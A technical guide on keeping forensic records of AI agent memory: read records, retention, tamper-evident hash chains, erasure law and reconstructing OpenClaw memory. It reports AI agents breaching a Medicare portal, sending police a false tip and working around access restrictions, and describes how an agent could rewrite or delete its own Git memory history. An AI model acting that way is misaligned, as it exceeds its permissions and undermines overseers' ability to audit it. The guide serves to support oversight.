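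Each link has a weight *w* of at most 1, and the model states its confidence *c* in each change. Leaving out the checks that keep weights within their limits, the updates are:

strengthen: *w* → *w* + (1 − *w*)*c*

weaken: *w* → *w* − (*w* − *w*<sub>min</sub>)*c*

Here *w*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest weight allowed. If a link has a weight of 0.5 and the model strengthens it with a confidence of 0.6, the weight rises to 0.8. Later searches use the weights to rank the memories they reach through links. The same refund query could therefore return different memories on 9 and 10 June, even though no memory's text had changed.

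The updates raised REALM's accuracy from 73.96% to 75.97% on LoCoMo and from 62.98% to 65.11% on LongMemEval, two tests of memory over long conversations. But with these updates, any search may also write to memory. If a search returns ten memories, the model could change the links between as many as 45 pairs.

A history of the text alone would not include these changes. To make them replayable, the log should record, for each changed link, the old and new weights, the query that led to the change, the model and the time.

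Rerunning the old searches is a poor substitute for keeping the sources, because it may not recreate the same links in the graph. REALM's accuracy stayed about the same when Song and colleagues shuffled the order of the questions, but graphs with different links can be equally accurate.

An investigator also shouldn't search the live memory of such a system, because each query could alter the evidence. They should work on a copy with the updates switched off.

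## Recording which memories an action used

Even if the refund agent's store had kept every version in commit order, and an investigator could rebuild it as it stood at 14:32 on 10 June, the investigator wouldn't know what the model had received. A search may have returned only five of 10,000 memories. The agent may have loaded a file at 9:00 and not reread it since, or its software may have read an outdated cached copy (a temporary duplicate kept for speed). To show what the model received, the software has to write a read record each time it gives memories to the model.

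### What a read record contains

Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, asks for a record of where an agent's inputs came from, when it retrieved them, which agent consumed them, and whether they influenced a decision or entered memory. Software can log all of this except influence, which an investigator has to test separately. For memory reads, these fields are enough:

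| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Session, read and action IDs | Connect the read to the transcript and to what the agent did next |
| Store and commit number | Identify the state that the software read |
| Version IDs | Find the saved texts |
| Content hashes | Check that a saved text is the one the model received |
| Query and filters | Repeat the search |
| Ranked results | Show what the search found, including memories the software then left out |
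| Time of delivery | Place the read before or after other events |

For the refund, the record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "read_id": "r-55120",
  "session_id": "s-2291",
  "customer_id": 4417,
  "store": "customer-memory",
  "commit": 8140,
  "query": "refund limit for customer 4417",
  "filters": {"current": true},
  "results": [
    {"rank": 1, "version": "m90:v1", "sha256": "7d1f...", "delivered": true},
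    {"rank": 2, "version": "m12:v3", "sha256": "b803...", "delivered": true},
    {"rank": 3, "version": "m95:v1", "sha256": "41ce...", "delivered": true},
    {"rank": 4, "version": "m20:v2", "sha256": "e69a...", "delivered": false}
  ],
  "delivered_at": "2026-06-10T14:32:00Z"
}
```

When the agent pays, the software logs the action and lists the reads that came before it:

```json
{
  "action_id": "refund-8841",
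  "session_id": "s-2291",
  "at": "2026-06-10T14:32:09Z",
  "reads": ["r-55120"]
}
```

The link belongs in the action's entry because the agent's next action is still unknown when the read is recorded at 14:32:00. Adding the link to the read record later would mean editing a log that should be append-only.

Version `m90:v1` is the $500 sentence and `m95:v1` is the report of the broken lamp. The investigator now knows that the model received both memories nine seconds before it paid, and that this search didn't return a $50 limit. The note at rank 4, about asking for photos of damage, was in the store and in the search results but was not passed to the model.

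The program that runs the agent should write this record after the last step that can drop or shorten a memory. The database's own log is written too early, since a reranker or a length limit may still remove some of what the database returned. Pan's *Agent Incident Forensics* similarly recommends saving the text of any prompt as it reached the model. It also recommends indexing such records by customer or transaction, because an investigator usually starts with a complaint about a particular refund and doesn't have a session ID.

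Claude's memory stores have no separate log of reads. According to Anthropic, reads appear in a session's events as ordinary tool calls and results. An ordinary file read returns text without a version ID, so the investigator has to hash the text and look for a saved version with the same hash. If the agent printed only one line of the file, the hash won't match, and the investigator has to search the old versions for that line. A script could also read the limit from the file and pay the refund without printing anything, leaving no memory text in the events.

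### IDs, hashes and full text

Suppose an agent reads memory 1,000 times a day and each read returns five 1 KB memories. A version ID takes 16 bytes, and a SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes.

| Saved for each memory delivered | New data per day | What remains if the store deletes the version |
|---|---|---|
| Version ID | 80 KB | Evidence that the model received some version of that memory |
| Version ID and hash | 240 KB | The same, plus a way to check a copy found elsewhere |
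| Version ID and hash, with each text archived once | 440 KB | The full text, in one place |
| Version ID and full text every time | 5.1 MB | The full text, in as many copies as there were deliveries |

Pan recommends archiving prompts and tool results this way, with each text stored once under its hash. If someone alters an archived text, it no longer matches its hash. The 440 KB figure assumes 200 new texts a day, as in the earlier storage example, and excludes up to 10 MB of one-time storage for existing memories.

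An investigator who finds a likely sentence in a backup can compare its hash with the recorded one to check whether it is identical to the deleted sentence. A hash can't be turned back into text, but it can confirm a guess. If the investigator knows the wording of the refund sentence but not the amount, a program can try every whole-dollar figure up to $10,000 in less than a second. Anyone else who obtains the records can do the same, so a hash of a short personal fact isn't anonymous.

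The team should save the hash in its own records, because the store may not keep it. *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, says that redaction clears a version's content, path and hash and keeps only the author and time. When a customer deletes a memory, the small memory service described in Agent402's *Memory and Coordination* blanks the content of the related log entries but keeps their hashes, so that each entry still links to the next. The order of events can still be checked, but nobody can recompute the hash of a blanked entry.

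For an agent that pays refunds, IDs and hashes with one archived copy of each text are the best choice.

Storing the full text of memories in every record takes more than ten times the space and creates up to 5,000 copies a day that someone must search to erase a customer's data.

### When the agent's copy and the store differ

A store that several agents share can change during a session. Suppose the refund agent opens the customer's file at 14:20 and gets the $500 limit. Another agent changes the limit to $50 at 14:30, and the refund agent pays at 14:32 without reopening the file. An as-of query for 14:32 returns $50, although the model had received only the $500 limit. The investigator should therefore query the store as of the delivery time in the read record.

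Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that several agents can share a store with different levels of access. A file that one agent can only read may therefore still change while that agent works. If the refund agent had reopened the file at 14:31, it would have had both limits in its context. The refund's log entry would then list two reads, and the investigator shouldn't assume that the model followed the newer one.

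Recording which memories an action used is harder when the agent reads a local copy. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says that when customers run a Claude agent's tools on their own servers, a worker program downloads a copy of each memory store for the session, and the agent reads that copy. *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores* adds that the worker syncs after tool calls, at most once every 15 seconds by default, and once more when the session ends. A change made in one self-hosted session reaches another only after both workers have synced.

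Fifteen seconds is not the longest possible delay. A session that spends half an hour waiting for a customer's reply makes no tool calls, so on this description its copy gets no updates. The next read then comes from the old copy, and the sync follows it:

| Time | Event | Limit in the store | Limit in the refund agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The refund agent's worker syncs, and the agent waits for a reply | $500 | $500 |
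| 14:20:00 | Another agent writes $50, and its worker syncs | $50 | $500 |
| 14:32:00 | The refund agent reads the file | $50 | $500 |
| 14:32:01 | The refund agent's worker syncs | $50 | $50 |
| 14:32:09 | The refund agent pays $480 | $50 | $50 |

By the time of the payment, both the store and the local copy contain $50. Only the text the tool returned at 14:32:00 shows that the model read $500. The software should hash that text and log the ID of the version it downloaded, along with the time of the last sync. The hash alone isn't always enough to identify the version, since a rollback from $50 to $500 leaves two versions with identical text.

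Some text that an agent reads has no version in the store. MinIO's *How memory works* describes a storage product that keeps a file in a local staging directory while the agent writes to it, and uploads the result when the agent's program closes the file or asks for a save. An agent could read back an unsaved edit, act on it and change it again before the upload. The store would never receive the text the agent acted on, which is another reason to archive delivered texts separately.

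Mendral, a software company, argues against syncing local copies of memory at the end of a session. If three engineers start the agent on the same incident, all three sessions work from stale memory until they finish. Mendral proposes keeping memories in a database instead. The program that runs the agent would fetch them when the agent asks and present them to the model as files. This also makes logging easier, because every read passes through one program.

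When an agent loads memory only at the start of a session, hundreds of actions can follow that one read. The software can record the read once and have every later action refer to that record. The record should cover only the text that the software loaded. If Claude Code loads only the beginning of MEMORY.md and the logger hashes the whole file, the hash will match a saved version that includes text the model never received. A product's own list of loaded files isn't a safe substitute for this record because it can be incomplete, like the one in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

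The loaded text may also drop out of the model's context before the action, because software compacts long sessions by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with something shorter. Anthropic's *Reference* lists an event, `agent.thread_context_compacted`, that marks when this happens. If the event falls between the read and the refund, the model may have had only a summary of the limit when it paid, so the investigator needs the summary too.

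In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, an agent that finds an outdated memory can by default correct MEMORY.md during the same run. The file may then differ at the end of the run from the one the agent started with. Developers can turn off these live updates to keep the agent from changing the file during the run, but other programs could still change it.

### Consistent states across several stores

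Suppose the refund agent keeps notes in files and searches them through a vector index. At 14:33:00 it writes a note that it has refunded $480, and at 14:33:04 indexing software adds the note to the index. In July, an investigator restores the files from a 14:30 snapshot and the index from a 14:35 snapshot:

| State | Note in the files | Note in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14:33:00 | No | No |
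| From 14:33:00 to 14:33:04 | Yes | No |
| After 14:33:04 | Yes | Yes |
| Restored combination | No | Yes |

The restored combination never existed. If the investigator uses it to repeat the agent's 14:32 search, the index returns a note that the customer has already received $480, and the agent appears to have paid twice.

The same mistake can undo a repair. In an example from tianpan.co's *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn*, a team discovers that an attacker has planted false memories and restores the memory store from an earlier backup. The index, which has its own snapshot schedule, still contains embeddings of the planted conversations, so searches keep finding them.

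The remedy is a manifest, a small file that lists the version of every store that belongs to one combined state:

```json
{
  "manifest_id": "man-0610-1430",
  "files": {"git_commit": "4be91c7", "last_change": 512},
  "index": {"table_version": 2291, "last_change": 512},
  "embedding_model": "provider, model name and version"
}
```

The two `last_change` values match, so the index had processed every change to the files up to number 512 and none after it. A manifest takes only a few hundred bytes because it contains no memories, but it's useless once a cleanup job deletes a version it lists.

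Software that reads each store's current version separately can recreate the original problem. If it reads the file store's version at 14:32:59 and the index's at 14:33:05, the manifest will again pair files that lack the note with an index that includes it. The simplest solution is to pause new writes, wait for the index to catch up, record the versions and then resume writes. As tianpan.co explains, storage engineers do much the same for a database spread over several disks, treating the disks as a consistency group and taking a snapshot of them all at one instant. An agent with 200 writes a day changes its memory about once every seven minutes, so a pause of a few seconds will rarely delay a write.

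For systems that can't pause, *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how to record a usable state of several connected processes while they keep running, without a shared clock. It compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. The photographers can't take all their pictures at the same instant or make the birds hold still, yet the combined picture has to make sense.

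In their simplest example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If a snapshot records the first process while it holds the token and the connection after the token is sent, the snapshot contains two tokens. If it records the connection before the token is sent and the process afterwards, it contains none. To prevent such impossible states, a snapshot that contains an event must also contain every event that happened before it, according to CSE138 Notes' *Snapshots of Distributed Systems*. "Before" here refers to cause and effect, such as sending a message and receiving it, because clocks on different machines may disagree.

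The restored combination breaks this rule because it includes the indexing of the note but not the writing of it. Having the note in the files but not yet in the index is acceptable, as long as the snapshot also records that the index update is pending.

Chandy and Lamport's method uses a marker, a special message that doesn't affect the ordinary work. For the files and the index, it works like this:

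1. The file store saves its version and puts a marker in the queue of changes going to the index, ahead of any later change.
2. The indexing software processes the queue in order.
3. When the indexing software reaches the marker, it saves the index's version.

Both saved versions include every change that precedes the marker and no change that follows it. The file version might date from 14:32:58, before the agent writes the refund note, and the index version from 14:33:02, before the indexing software reaches that note. The two versions are consistent with each other, even though they may never have been current at the same moment.

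If changes also flow from the index back to the files, each store sends the other a marker. A store that has already saved its version records the changes that arrive before the other's marker, and the snapshot includes them as changes in transit. The method assumes that the queue delivers every change in order, so it would not work with a queue that retries failed changes after newer ones have gone through.

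A consistent snapshot is right for restoring an agent, but it can be wrong as evidence of what one action used. If the agent searched at 14:33:02, it had a new file and an old index. Its read record should list that mismatched pair, because a matching pair from a manifest would not show what the agent had.

### Testing the record

A team can test its read records by rebuilding past reads. Software picks 60 records at random, retrieves the listed versions from the store's history, hashes their texts and compares these hashes with the recorded ones. A missing version counts as a mismatch. For reads that came from a search, this checks the texts but not their ranking, which an approximate index may not reproduce.

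Suppose a fraction *p* of all recorded reads can't be rebuilt correctly. The chance that 60 random samples contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049

If the failure rate were above 4.9%, a check of 60 samples would find no mismatches less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of samples approximates this bound, giving 5% here. One mismatch in 60 raises the bound to about 7.7%. The team should find the cause of even a single mismatch, since the same fault may affect many other reads.

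Sixty samples can't reliably detect rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, the test will still find no mismatches 55% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 samples without a mismatch. The test can also miss failures in a small group of reads. If one store receives a tenth of all reads, about six of the 60 samples will come from it, and six samples without a mismatch leave an upper bound of 39% on that store's failure rate. It's better to draw 60 samples from each store that matters and to include old reads, because a sample from last week can't show whether versions survive for three months.

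The test also can't find reads that nobody recorded, since it samples only from the records. To look for those, the team can pick 60 refunds at random from the payment system and check that each has an action entry with at least one read.

A logger that mistakenly hashes the store's current text instead of the text the model received can also pass, because every rebuilt version will match even when the agent used an outdated copy. To check for this, the team can change a memory while a test agent holds an old copy, have the agent read that copy, and confirm that the record lists the old version.

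## Retaining, protecting and erasing memory history

A read record that lists version `m90:v1` is of little use once the service has deleted that version. Hosted services delete old versions on a schedule, people and programs can alter the ones that remain, and the law sometimes requires operators to erase them.

### How long hosted services keep old versions

Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for 30 days after that version was written. It keeps the recent versions of a live memory regardless of age, but its guide doesn't specify how many. Versions remain after their memory is deleted, but deleting a whole store also deletes all its versions.

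According to Google Cloud, Memory Bank keeps revisions for 365 days by default, and developers can choose another period. When a person or the consolidation process deletes a memory, its revisions stay available for at most 48 hours. Suppose the refund agent had used Memory Bank, and the service had deleted the $500 memory at 16:10 on 10 June and created a new one for the $50 limit. The old text would have been gone by 16:10 on 12 June.

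Both services count the retention period from the day a version was written, so an old memory can have hardly any history. Suppose an agent stores a limit on 1 May, relies on it until 10 June and then deletes it. On Anthropic's service, the version with the limit is 40 days old by then, and because the memory is no longer live, the version is no longer guaranteed to be kept. In Memory Bank, if a memory goes unchanged for 13 months, its only revision expires while the memory is still in use. If a write then replaces the text, the service has no copy of what the agent relied on for more than a year.

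### Retention periods and the time it takes to find an incident

These retention periods matter because people won't act to preserve evidence of an incident until they know about it. In two incidents from 2026, the developer took about two months to find out. Neither is known to have involved agent memory, so they illustrate only the delay.

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email a day later.

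During a test on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic learned of it on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Landymore says the company told the police on 8 October, but Fortune and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) both give 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

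The timeline below adds a hypothetical memory version to each incident, saved on the day the agent acted:

| Event | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts and saves the version | 19 June | 18 July |
| Google's copy expires, if someone deleted the memory that day | 21 June | 20 July |
| Anthropic's copy may expire, unless it is a recent version of a live memory | 19 July | 17 August |
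| The developer knows of the incident | by 12 August | 28 September |
| The developer tells the agency concerned | 10 September | 7 October |
| Google's copy expires, if the memory still exists | 19 June 2027 | 18 July 2027 |

In both cases, Anthropic's 30-day guarantee would have expired before the developer knew there was anything to preserve. Google's default would have been long enough, but only if nobody had deleted the memory.

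Discovery can take much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January that the company identified only in August. The company's original scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant ones, and it later searched about 481 million. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. Such searches can cover only the records someone has kept, so the known delays probably understate how long incidents go unnoticed.

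An investigator may also need to return to the evidence after the first report of an incident is out, because that report may need correcting. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

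For an agent that can pay money or contact outsiders, a year is a sensible minimum for keeping memory history, since the text takes up little space. On Anthropic's service, this means exporting new versions through the API, and a daily job leaves plenty of time to repair a failed export. With Memory Bank, a daily job leaves only one spare day for repairs. The job also has to save the name of every memory it finds, because listing a deleted memory's revisions requires it.

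Providers' request logs aren't a dependable substitute for retained memory history. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog post, reports that OpenAI's API keeps these logs for 30 days by default and doesn't keep them for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

### Keeping the history out of the agent's reach

An old version is weak evidence if the agent could have changed it. Darinor recommends that only the program that runs the agent write to the history, using a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. Investigators read the history with a different credential, preferably on different infrastructure.

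An agent can damage its own history without trying to hide anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. If a user tells an agent to remove a leaked password from its memory, and old versions still contain the password, an agent that tends to work around restrictions might delete those versions too.

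On Anthropic's hosted service, an agent that edits files in its memory directory can only add versions. Redacting versions and deleting stores require the API, so an API key with those powers should never be in the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment where its tools run. Memory Bank needs more care because a single write request can turn revisions off or make the new revision expire very soon. A program with write permission can therefore change a memory and leave no lasting trace. A team can prevent this by sending all writes through a small service that sets these options itself.

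A Git repository inside the memory directory gives the agent everything it needs to rewrite the past. With a shell, it can amend a commit, rebase a branch or force a push, and then clear the reflog. It is safer to keep the repository where the agent has no access and let the program that runs the agent make the commits:

```sh
cd "$MEMORY_DIR"
export GIT_DIR=/srv/history/agent-7.git
export GIT_WORK_TREE="$MEMORY_DIR"
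git add -A -f
git diff --cached --quiet ||
  git commit -q -m "session $SESSION_ID turn $TURN"
```

The agent sees ordinary files and no `.git` folder. Without the `-f` option to `git add`, the agent could keep a file out of the history by listing it in `.gitignore`. If the agent creates a repository in a subfolder, Git saves only that repository's current commit ID and none of its files, so the program should reject any `.git` folder in the memory directory.

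Agents that commit their own memory changes, like Letta's, need a protected remote copy. The Git settings `receive.denyNonFastForwards` and `receive.denyDeletes` make the receiving server reject pushes that rewrite or delete a branch. They protect a commit only after it reaches the server, so the agent can still amend one that it hasn't pushed.

### Write-once storage

Separate credentials keep the agent out of the history, but an administrator can still delete it. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record until a set date. Amazon's S3 offers this as Object Lock, which has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode nobody can, not even the account's owner, and the only way to remove the data early is to close the account.

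Governance mode is enough to protect records from accidents and cleanup scripts. An operator that may have to convince a court or regulator that it didn't tamper with its own records needs compliance mode. However, compliance mode also prevents the operator from removing data stored by mistake. If a customer's medical details end up in a record with a one-year lock, the operator can't remove them until the lock expires. Encrypting personal text before storing it is safer because the operator can later make the text unreadable by destroying the key.

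Write-once storage protects only what reaches it, so a false entry stays false and a write that nobody logged stays missing.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash chain makes alterations detectable even in storage that permits them. Each entry contains a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

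Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the content of entry *i*, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A toy function that is easier to check by hand multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the dollar amount in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 1 as its previous hash.

Suppose the person who should have updated the refund limit on 5 June wants to blame the agent. They change the first entry from $500 to $50, so the store seems to have had the right limit all along.

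| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit stored on 1 June | $500 | 507 | $50 | 57 |
| 2. Refund noted on 10 June, 14:33 | $480 | 29 | $480 | 879 |
| 3. Limit replaced on 10 June, 16:10 | $50 | 253 | $50 | 203 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the check fails at entry 1, because its stored hash is still 507 but its content now gives 57. If they correct that hash to 57, the check fails at entry 2, because its stored hash is 29 but its content and the new previous hash give 879. Correcting entry 2's hash moves the failure to entry 3.

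Once the forger has also corrected entry 3, every hash matches and the chain passes the check. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do this in moments, with SHA-256 as easily as with the toy function, because computing hashes requires no secret. A copy of the original last hash, 253, exposes the forgery if it is stored where the forger can't change it. The rewritten chain ends in 203, and with a real hash function the forger can't make it end in the original value.

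The copy should include the entry's number. If someone deletes entry 3, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain ending in 29, and a reader can detect the deletion only from a note that entry 3 had the hash 253.

The outside copy of the hash could be in a write-once bucket in another account, with an auditor, or with a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time it received it. A forger can rewrite entries unnoticed if they were made after the last copy was sent. If the software sends the hash hourly, that is up to an hour of entries. The copy proves only that the entries existed by the time the software sent it, so an entry written at 16:10 but dated 14:00 would pass if the next copy left at 17:00.

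Git commits already form a hash chain, because each commit's ID depends on its files and its parent's ID. A team that uses Git therefore needs to save only the newest commit ID elsewhere after each push. Records of memory reads partly serve the same purpose if the team keeps them in a separate system, since each one shows the ID or hash of a text at a known time.

### When the law requires erasure

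Refund limits, complaints and preferences are personal data when they concern an identifiable customer, and so are old versions of them. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organization to erase their personal data in several cases, such as when the organization no longer needs the data for the purpose it was collected for, or when they have withdrawn the consent on which the processing relied. Hiding an old memory from the agent's searches doesn't erase it. Article 12 gives the organization one month to respond, or up to three for complex or numerous requests.

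The two Article 17 exceptions most relevant to agent memory apply where processing is necessary to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A general wish to be able to investigate the agent someday isn't an exception. An operator that has set a fixed period for auditing refunds can argue that it still needs the data for that purpose. But if the operator relies on its own legitimate interests, the customer can object under Article 21, and the operator must then show compelling grounds that override the customer's interests.

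Suppose the customer disputes the $480 refund in July and asks the company to erase everything. The company can probably keep the versions that concern the limit, the broken lamp and the payment, because it may need them to defend itself against a claim. It has no such reason to keep a note that the customer prefers email. The regulation doesn't specify how likely a claim has to be, so the decision is harder when nobody has complained yet.

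Quick erasure can also hurt the customer, who may need the history to prove their own case. Article 18 lets people ask the organization to restrict the data instead, so it keeps the data but, with few exceptions, stops using it. For agent memory, the operator would move the versions to an archive that the agent can't search.

### Litigation holds

A litigation hold is an instruction within an organization to stop deleting material that may be relevant to a lawsuit. In the United States, the duty to preserve generally begins when an organization should reasonably expect litigation, which can be well before anyone sues. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure the harm. The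 court can tell a jury to presume that the information was unfavorable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

A hold on agent memory has to stop automatic deletions. A consolidation job may merge the relevant notes overnight, or a version may expire after 30 days. An email telling staff to keep their files prevents neither, so the team should export the history immediately and then pause consolidation and expiry for the stores involved.

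A foreign legal hold can conflict with European law. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The obligation to keep preserving new data ended that September. A US order isn't a legal obligation under EU or member state law, so a company in that position has to rely on the exception for legal claims, which covers only the data necessary for those claims.

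### Whether memory counts as a log under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed amendments that postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The dates may change again, so a team should check the current text before planning around them. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an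 agent that assesses people's creditworthiness usually is.

The Act doesn't mention agent memory, and it is unsettled whether the contents of a memory count as logs. A version history is an automatic record of events, and under Article 12 logs should help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. An investigator who knows that the agent read `m90:v1`, but not what that version contained, can do little to identify risks or monitor operation, which favors counting the contents as logs.

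The same article also supports a narrower reading. For certain biometric identification systems, the minimum log contents include the input data that led to a match and the reference database the system searched. Logs can therefore include content, but this requirement applies only to those systems and seems to require only the database's identity, not a copy of it. By analogy, a read record with version IDs might be enough for an agent.

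The six-month minimum doesn't settle the conflict with erasure either. The AI Act makes the minimum subject to other EU law, in particular data protection law, while the GDPR makes an exception for data that a legal obligation requires an organization to keep, so each law refers to the other. In practice, a team can keep the read records as logs for the whole period, with IDs and hashes but no personal text, and store the texts separately so that it can erase one customer's texts without changing the records.

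Six months is also a short time for an investigation. An incident that happens in January and is discovered in August, like the one Anthropic found, is discovered more than six months later.

### What an investigator can prove after an erasure

According to Anthropic, a redacted memory version on its service still shows who wrote it, when they wrote it and when it was redacted, but not its text, path, size or hash. Developers can't redact the current version of a live memory until they write a new version or delete the memory.

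A redacted history can still show that a memory changed, though not always what changed. Suppose someone has redacted the 1 June version of the refund limit. Anthropic's service adds a version only when a write changes something, so the version from 16:10 on 10 June proves that the memory changed after the refund. But the write could have changed the text or the path, and redaction has cleared both from the old version, so the investigator can't show that the limit itself changed.

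The software can also encrypt each customer's memory versions with a separate key, stored apart from the data. To erase a customer's history, the operator destroys that customer's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups and write-once storage. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wrote in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that destroying a key comes close to erasure but didn't treat the two as the same.

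The method fails wherever a readable copy exists. Prompts, session transcripts and vector indexes often contain the same text, and a backup of the key store may contain the key. A memory consolidated from several customers' notes has no single owner, so the software should not merge memories across customers.

| Method | What remains in the store | What the investigator can show about the $500 limit |
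|---|---|---|
| Redaction on Anthropic's service | Times, writer, type of change | A version existed from 1 June, and the memory changed at 16:10 on 10 June |
| Destroying the key | Encrypted text and any unencrypted log fields | The same, plus the text's approximate length and, if the log names it unencrypted, the file |
| Full deletion | Nothing | Nothing, unless another record mentions the version |

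Full deletion may also leave an investigator unable to tell an erased memory from one that never existed. If a hash chain covers the texts themselves, deleting one breaks verification of every later entry. A chain should therefore cover a hash of each text instead, so that the text can be deleted without breaking the chain.

Anyone who has that hash can recover a short erased text by guessing it and checking each guess against the hash. The plain hashes in the refund agent's read records have the same weakness. Under the GDPR, data that someone can link to a person using additional information is still personal data, so an erasure that leaves such hashes behind may be incomplete.

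The remedy is to add a salt, a random number hashed along with the text. With a 128-bit salt, a program making ten billion guesses a second would need about 10<sup>21</sup> years to try every value. The operator has to store the salt with the text and erase it with the text, because a salt left beside the hash makes guessing easy again. For read records, a keyed hash with one secret key per customer is more convenient, because identical texts still give identical hashes until the operator destroys the key.

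After that, nobody can check a guess, not even an investigator who later finds the sentence in an old email. If a dispute is likely, the operator can have a lawyer or another outside custodian hold the salt or key until the claim ends, provided the exception for legal claims covers it.

Each erasure needs its own entry in the event log, with the version IDs, the date, the legal ground and the person who approved it, but none of the erased text. Without that entry, an investigator who finds a blank version can't tell whether the text was erased at a customer's request or to hide a mistake.

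## Recovering past memory when no versions were kept

If the operator kept no Git history, hosted versions or read records, an investigator has to reconstruct past memory from material the software left behind for other reasons, such as transcripts, backups, database logs and deleted data that is still on disk. These traces are rarely enough to reconstruct the whole store at a chosen moment, but they can often establish the wording of a single memory.

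### The OpenClaw study

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what it leaves on disk. Gruber and Hilgert first read the source code to learn where the program might store data. Then they installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and saved a disk image, a complete copy of the disk.

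The researchers performed one action at a time, such as sending the assistant a message, and saved another image after each. Software compared each pair of images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, the researchers opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had entered.

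An investigator usually has only the last image, but can use the resulting catalog to find the right files in it. Gruber and Hilgert didn't test how long the traces last, and they left out main memory and network traffic. Apart from the runtime logs, nearly everything they found was in a hidden folder called `.openclaw`:

| Trace | Contents | Does it preserve earlier states? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated daily notes | Notes the agent adds during the day | Yes, if nobody has edited old notes |
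| `MEMORY.md` | Curated long-term memory, loaded into the prompt | No |
| `USER.md` | Facts about the user | No |
| SQLite vector index | Passages from memory files, with embeddings | Not by design, though deleted rows may remain |
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls and their results | Yes, for text the agent read or wrote |
| Configuration backups | Old settings | Yes, but only of settings |
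| Runtime logs | Program events | For about 24 hours |

If the note for 1 June contains the $500 refund limit, the agent probably recorded it that day, though the file's name doesn't give the hour. The configuration backups help establish which model the agent used and which permissions it had, but they don't contain memories. Each backup shows when it was last changed, so the settings in force at 14:32 on 10 June are those in the newest backup from before then.

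Transcripts are the richest source. In this version, when a user deleted a session in the ordinary way, OpenClaw kept the transcript's content and only added `.deleted` and the time to the file name.

### Replaying the agent's edits

A transcript records each call to the `read`, `write` and `edit` tools along with the text involved. Gruber and Hilgert propose using these calls to rebuild old versions of memory files. In order, the work looks like this:

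1. Image the disk before restarting or shutting down the agent. Starting OpenClaw triggers the deletion of old logs, and closing a SQLite database can delete its log file. For a virtual machine, a snapshot of the running system is best.
2. Find the last complete text of the file from before the moment in question. It may be in the result of a `read` call, in a `write` call or in a backup.
3. Apply the later `write` and `edit` calls in order, up to that moment. Include every session that could reach the file, such as those of subagents and scheduled tasks, and skip calls that returned an error.
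4. Mark each place where the software compacted the conversation, since the model may have lost text it read earlier.
5. Carry the replay on to the present, and compare the result with the file on the disk and its modification time.

Suppose the refund agent runs on OpenClaw and has a `MEMORY.md` of four lines. On the morning of 9 June, it reads the whole file:

```text
Customer 4417: refunds up to $500
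Ask a manager before refunding more than $600
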